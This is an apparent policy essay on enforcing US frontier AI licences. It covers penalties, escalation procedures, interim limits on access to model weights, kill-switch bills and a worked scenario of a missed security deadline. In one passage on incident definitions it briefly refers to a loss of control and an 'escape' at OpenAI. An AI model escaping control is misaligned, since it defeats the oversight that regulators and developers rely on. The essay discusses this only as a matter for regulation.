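Recent proposals pay more attention to enforcement. Brookings' *Congress must pass a new federal law on AI governance* proposes serious civil and criminal penalties for "material non-compliance", so someone would have to decide what is material. *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, calls for a clearly defined procedure to restrict or pause a model in the most serious cases, but does not set out the steps.

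Under the framework Anthropic (2026) published in June, fines would rise with repeated violations and with the developer's worldwide revenue. The framework also includes an option for an agency to ban a developer from deploying further models until it corrects a violation and, in extreme cases, to restrict models already in use.

Under the framework, the violations that could lead to a ban are missing reports or evaluations, an unsuitable evaluator, an evaluator with too little time or access, and a finding that deployed models pose a significant risk of catastrophe. The framework would also require a security programme, but it doesn't include a missed security deadline among these violations or among the failures for which it recommends fines. A developer with poor security might therefore be free to keep releasing new models. Anthropic would be one of the regulated companies, so Congress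 has good reason to check what such lists leave out.

### The case against licensing

In 2023 OpenAI advocated licences for powerful models, according to CSIS' *Toward a Federal Framework*, but political concern has since shifted towards overregulation.

Some fear that licensing would protect the leading companies. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, compares the audits and evaluations in a blueprint OpenAI published in June to a tollbooth that a start-up reaches just as it tries to join the leaders. When Anthropic published its own proposals, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that critics would accuse the company of trying to lock in its dominance.

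A high threshold exempts most small companies. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), for instance, covers only a handful of well-resourced developers. The regulatory burden would then fall on the sixth or seventh company to reach the threshold, which might be best placed to challenge the leaders. An escalation procedure would add to that burden, but published deadlines may suit a newcomer better than case-by-case leniency, which tends to favour large firms.

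Governments may also lack the expertise. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, gives the example of the bureau that enforces US export controls on AI chips. It has lacked the money to enforce them properly and relies on outdated computer systems, even though the controls have often had support from both parties. Ball accepts that the American and British AI safety institutes have recruited able staff. Weak expertise would be a bigger problem for judging whether a model's safeguards work, which few officials can do, than for noticing that a report is late.

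The events of June made the fear of political misuse harder to answer. The Center for American Progress imagines an administration that gives the Republican National Committee early access to a new model before an election and refuses it to the Democrats. Ball worries that a central regulator would give lawyers, teachers and media companies a single place to lobby against products that compete with them. An escalation procedure cannot stop a determined president, but it can make favouritism easier to detect, provided that officials must record unusually harsh decisions as well as lenient ones.

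Ball instead proposes that the government license competing private bodies, which would certify developers who chose to join. A certified developer could not be sued for harm caused by people who misused its models. The private body could withdraw that protection if the developer broke the rules, and the government could revoke the licence of a body that ignored breaches.

This would give regulators a sanction they could use, because withdrawing legal protection hurts the developer without cutting off its customers. But developers would choose their own regulator and might prefer a patient one. To guard against this, Ball proposes yearly audits of developers and periodic audits of the private bodies. Even so, each body would need a rule on when to withdraw protection, and the government would need a rule on when to stop tolerating a lax body.

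### The procedure, part by part

Some parts of an escalation procedure already appear in bills. King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* describes a bill that would require developers to give the National Security Agency access to their models for testing. A developer that refused would get a notice and seven days to comply, after which it could be fined at least $100,000 for each day the model stayed available without the guidance resulting from the testing. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a Senate bill, would also impose steep daily fines and make deployment conditional on compliance, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*.

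The AI Kill Switch Act would let the Department of Homeland Security order companies to shut down or slow dangerous models. Companies would have to build the technical means to do so, according to Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026).

The table combines these pieces with lessons from older industries. Nobody has tested the combination.

| Part | What the licence could say | Where it comes from |
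|---|---|---|
| **Triggers** | A missed security deadline; an incident report more than 15 days late in coming; a failed or missing evaluation; a false statement | The last three adapt duties proposed by Anthropic; the security deadline is an inference from CFATS |
| **Remedy period** | Seven days to hand over information; 30 days for most security faults; none for a false statement | Seven days adapts the bill described by King & Spalding; the rest is illustrative |
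| **Interim limits** | Fewer people with access; no more capable model at the affected site; no new releases if the fault is serious | The ban on releases adapts a remedy in Anthropic's framework; the other limits are inferences |
| **Default steps** | A binding order with daily fines, then suspension of the affected activity, then revocation | Daily fines appear in several bills; the sequence is an inference from older industries |
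| **Deviation** | A named senior official signs reasons and an end date | An inference from the NRC's Action Matrix |
| **Register** | Every open fault, with its original deadline, extensions and proof of repair | An inference from CFATS and California's water boards |

The clock for a missed deadline should start on the date in the licence. If it started on the date of a formal finding, officials could delay it by putting off the finding, as they could under the chemical security law. The 15 days for an incident report would run from when the developer discovered the incident or had good reason to believe it had occurred, so the licence should also require logs that show when staff first knew.

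The definition of an incident also affects whether escalation begins. The House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would count any loss of control of a frontier model and any unauthorised access to its weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how the model behaves. Anthropic's framework, like SB 53, would count a loss of control only if it caused death or injury, so an escape like the one at OpenAI might never trigger escalation.

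Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that if companies come under regulation when they discover a dangerous property, they have a reason not to look for one. A licence that punished bad test results would create the same incentive. A developer that tests a model, finds a serious problem and reports it promptly should therefore face only a delay to that model's release, while one that skips the test should face both a delay and a fine.

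The regulator needs its own deadline for evaluations. Under OpenAI's blueprint, according to Khan, a government evaluator would test models before release but could not block them, and a developer could go ahead if the evaluator ran out of time. An understaffed agency would then approve models by default. A licence could reverse this default by keeping the model unreleased while a named official explains the delay. A short limit on the delay and a right to go to court would prevent the agency from holding a model back forever.

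A false statement should lead straight to formal enforcement, because a later true one cannot repair it. But proving that a company lied may take months. The regulator could set a date by which an official must bring the case, close it or sign an extension, so that the investigation does not become another form of open-ended forbearance.

Interim limits would do the most to make it safe for a regulator to give a developer more time. Like the ammonia plant that could keep running if it left its tank half empty, a developer with a security fault could keep serving customers if it cut the number of staff who can reach the weights and kept newer, more capable models off the affected machines. These limits should apply automatically when a deadline is missed, because officials know least about the fault in the first days afterwards.

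An official who wanted to wait longer would have to state facts that somebody could check later, such as the delivery date of new hardware. The official should not belong to the team that deals with the developer every week, and a second extension should need approval from someone more senior. The same rule should apply to an official who wants to skip a step and shut a model down at once. In an emergency, however, the written reasons could follow within a day or two, and the order should lapse unless the official renews it. Anthropic's framework includes quick court review and a duty to treat equally capable models alike, which would help.

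Developers could report to the register each time they repair a weakness found by their own security tests. Anthropic's framework already suggests that developers tell the agency the categories of findings and the state of repairs. Most entries would have to stay secret until the weakness was repaired, but an auditor should hold a second copy, given what happened to the CFATS data.

### One missed security deadline, three regulators

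Suppose a developer's licence requires that, from 1 March, no employee can copy the weights of its best model without a colleague's approval. On 2 March the regulator has no proof that the developer has met this condition.

The fault is trivial if the new control works but the outside auditor who must confirm it is busy until 22 March. It is grave if any of 400 employees can still copy the weights on their own without setting off an alarm.

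Under informal forbearance, the grave case begins when a manager explains by phone that some hardware is late, and an inspector agrees to look again in June. In June the inspector postpones the check to September. In July the developer finishes a more capable model and stores it on the same machines. By September the inspector has changed jobs. A year after the deadline, 400 people can copy two models instead of one, though no one has decided that this should be allowed.

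Under automatic suspension, the developer loses permission on 2 March to train models or offer them to customers. This gives it a strong reason to hurry, and it finishes the work in six weeks. It meets its deadlines for the rest of the year, but it also argues for vaguer ones, and other developers become more careful about what they tell inspectors.

The procedure sets a default step, and officials record any deviation from it. The missed date opens a case in the register. From 2 March the developer may give only 20 people access to the weights and may not store a more capable model on the site. The hardware is still late when the remedy period ends on 31 March, so an official signs an extension to 30 April and keeps the limits in place. On 30 April the work is unfinished, and the head of the agency refuses a second extension. The agency then issues an order, with a daily fine, requiring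 the developer to fix the machines or move the weights to a site that complies. The developer moves them by 20 May. Inspectors test the new site in June, close the case, and test the site again in December to see whether the improvement has lasted.

Each regulator makes mistakes.

| | If the fault is trivial | If the fault is grave |
|---|---|---|
| **Informal forbearance** | Waiting does no harm, but nobody records the delay, so a habit of lateness would go unnoticed | Two models stay exposed for a year |
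| **Automatic suspension** | Customers lose the service for three weeks because an auditor was busy | Customers lose the service, but 400 people can still copy the weights until the repair is done |
| **Default step with recorded deviation** | Officials and the developer spend time on paperwork and on limits that were not needed | 20 people can still copy the weights for 11 weeks, which is too long if one of them is a thief |

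Most surprisingly, automatic suspension fails in the grave case. Stopping sales does not protect the weights from theft, and the lost revenue might slow the repair. The sanction should therefore first reduce the risk of theft, by limiting access to the weights or moving them, before restricting the service.

The third regulator depends heavily on judging the fault correctly. An official who mistook the grave fault for the trivial one might lift the limits on 3 March and enter a signed but badly mistaken decision in the register. An auditor could later find the mistake and see who made it, but the procedure would not have prevented a theft in the meantime. A regulator with few experts would make such mistakes more often.

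### Why a year is a long time to wait

The late chemical facilities in GAO's 2015 audit needed another three weeks to a year. The danger from a chemical tank changes little over a year, but a frontier developer may train several new models in that time.

METR, a research organisation, tracks this progress by the length of the tasks that a model can complete half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need to do them. Anthropic said in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that this length was doubling roughly every four months. The UK AI Security Institute published an estimate in May that the doubling time was 4.2 months for tasks that models complete 80% of the time.

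If task length doubles every four months, it grows by a factor of 2^(t/4) over t months. It would grow eightfold during a 12-month extension and by about 13% during a three-week one. The 12-month figure depends heavily on the doubling time. METR's January estimate of 89 days for the period since 2024 would give a factor of about 17, while the longer doubling time of about seven months for 2019 to 2025 would give about 3.3.

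A model that can complete tasks eight times as long is not eight times as dangerous, because the danger also depends on which tasks it can do, what safeguards it has and who can use it. METR says that its current tasks cannot reliably measure lengths above 16 hours, and the best models have probably passed that limit. The calculation shows only that the system at the end of a long extension may be very different from the one the official had in mind when signing.

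Progress also makes some thefts matter less over time. Ball expected in 2025 that a costly capability would become about ten times cheaper within roughly a year, so weights stolen today may soon give a thief little that others cannot get. But a security fault that stays open exposes each new model stored on the same machines when it is most valuable.

The interim limit on storing more capable models deals with much of this problem. If the developer cannot bring a new model to the site until it has repaired the fault, the danger does not grow during a long extension, and the developer has a strong commercial reason to finish the repair. An official who grants an extension without such a limit should have to assess the models the developer expects to have by the time the extension ends.

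### Where the comparison with older industries breaks down

The United States has only five to ten frontier AI companies, compared with thousands of high-risk chemical facilities under CFATS. Officials could probably remember every open case, so the register would be more useful for showing outsiders what officials had decided than for tracking cases. Numerical triggers like those for mines would not work, because a rate 25% above the national average means little when the average covers only five companies. Inspectors would also keep meeting the same few managers, which makes both cooperation and regulatory capture more likely.

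One advantage of having only about five laboratories to assess, Khan notes, is that a government team could be faster and more independent than a new industry of private assessors.

A second difference is that a model can be dangerous before anyone outside the company uses it. A nuclear operator needs permission to build a reactor and again to run it, whereas an AI developer can use a model internally as soon as training ends. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) cites an analysis suggesting that companies may use their most advanced systems internally for long periods without regulators being able to see it, including to develop the next systems.

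A licence required only for release would come too late to catch some of the worst faults. The FRONTIER Act would require large developers to report catastrophic risks from internal use as well, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan. A licence could go further by applying its security deadlines and interim limits from the start of training.

Kierans and colleagues still consider civilian nuclear power a close parallel, because both industries could cause harm too large for any company to pay for. But they accept that the sources and likelihood of an AI catastrophe are less clear. Any remedy period for a faulty AI safeguard, including the 30 days in the table, would be partly a guess, unlike the time limits in reactor licences.

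Suspension would also affect many more people than closing a mine or a laboratory. Ball and Ramakrishnan imagine a system that hundreds of millions of people, businesses and government agencies use every day. A regulator that could only switch such a system off would hardly ever do so. A licence could require developers to build and rehearse narrower controls, such as blocking one dangerous function, slowing the service or excluding new customers. The aim would be to avoid another worldwide shutdown like Anthropic's in June.

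Suspending a licence hardly works once the developer has published the model's weights, because anyone can download and modify the model, and even revocation affects only what the developer does next. Stolen weights are just as hard to recover. For a planned publication, the escalation procedure would have to finish before release, with every serious fault closed and no extensions past the release date. Americans for Responsible Innovation objects that the FRONTIER Act would let the government halt a deployment but leave the first decision to deploy a risky model to the developer. This objection is strongest for published weights, because the government may be unable to halt their use after release.

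Finally, the rules may go out of date. Many laws cover models trained with more than a set amount of computing power. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that OpenAI's o1-mini, a small model released in 2024, beat many larger models at mathematics and coding but almost certainly fell below the usual threshold. The FRONTIER Act would require officials to review its thresholds at least every two years, but task length would grow 64-fold in two years if it doubled every four months. Officials could also only raise the thresholds, so they could not use this power to cover a small but dangerous model.

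A threshold based on a company's spending should last longer, because the leading companies change more slowly than their models do. The deadlines in an escalation procedure would still need regular revision, and Mark and Scher warn that ordinary federal rule-making may be too slow for AI. Congress could set maximum remedy periods in law and let the regulator shorten them quickly, but require full public comment before it lengthens them.
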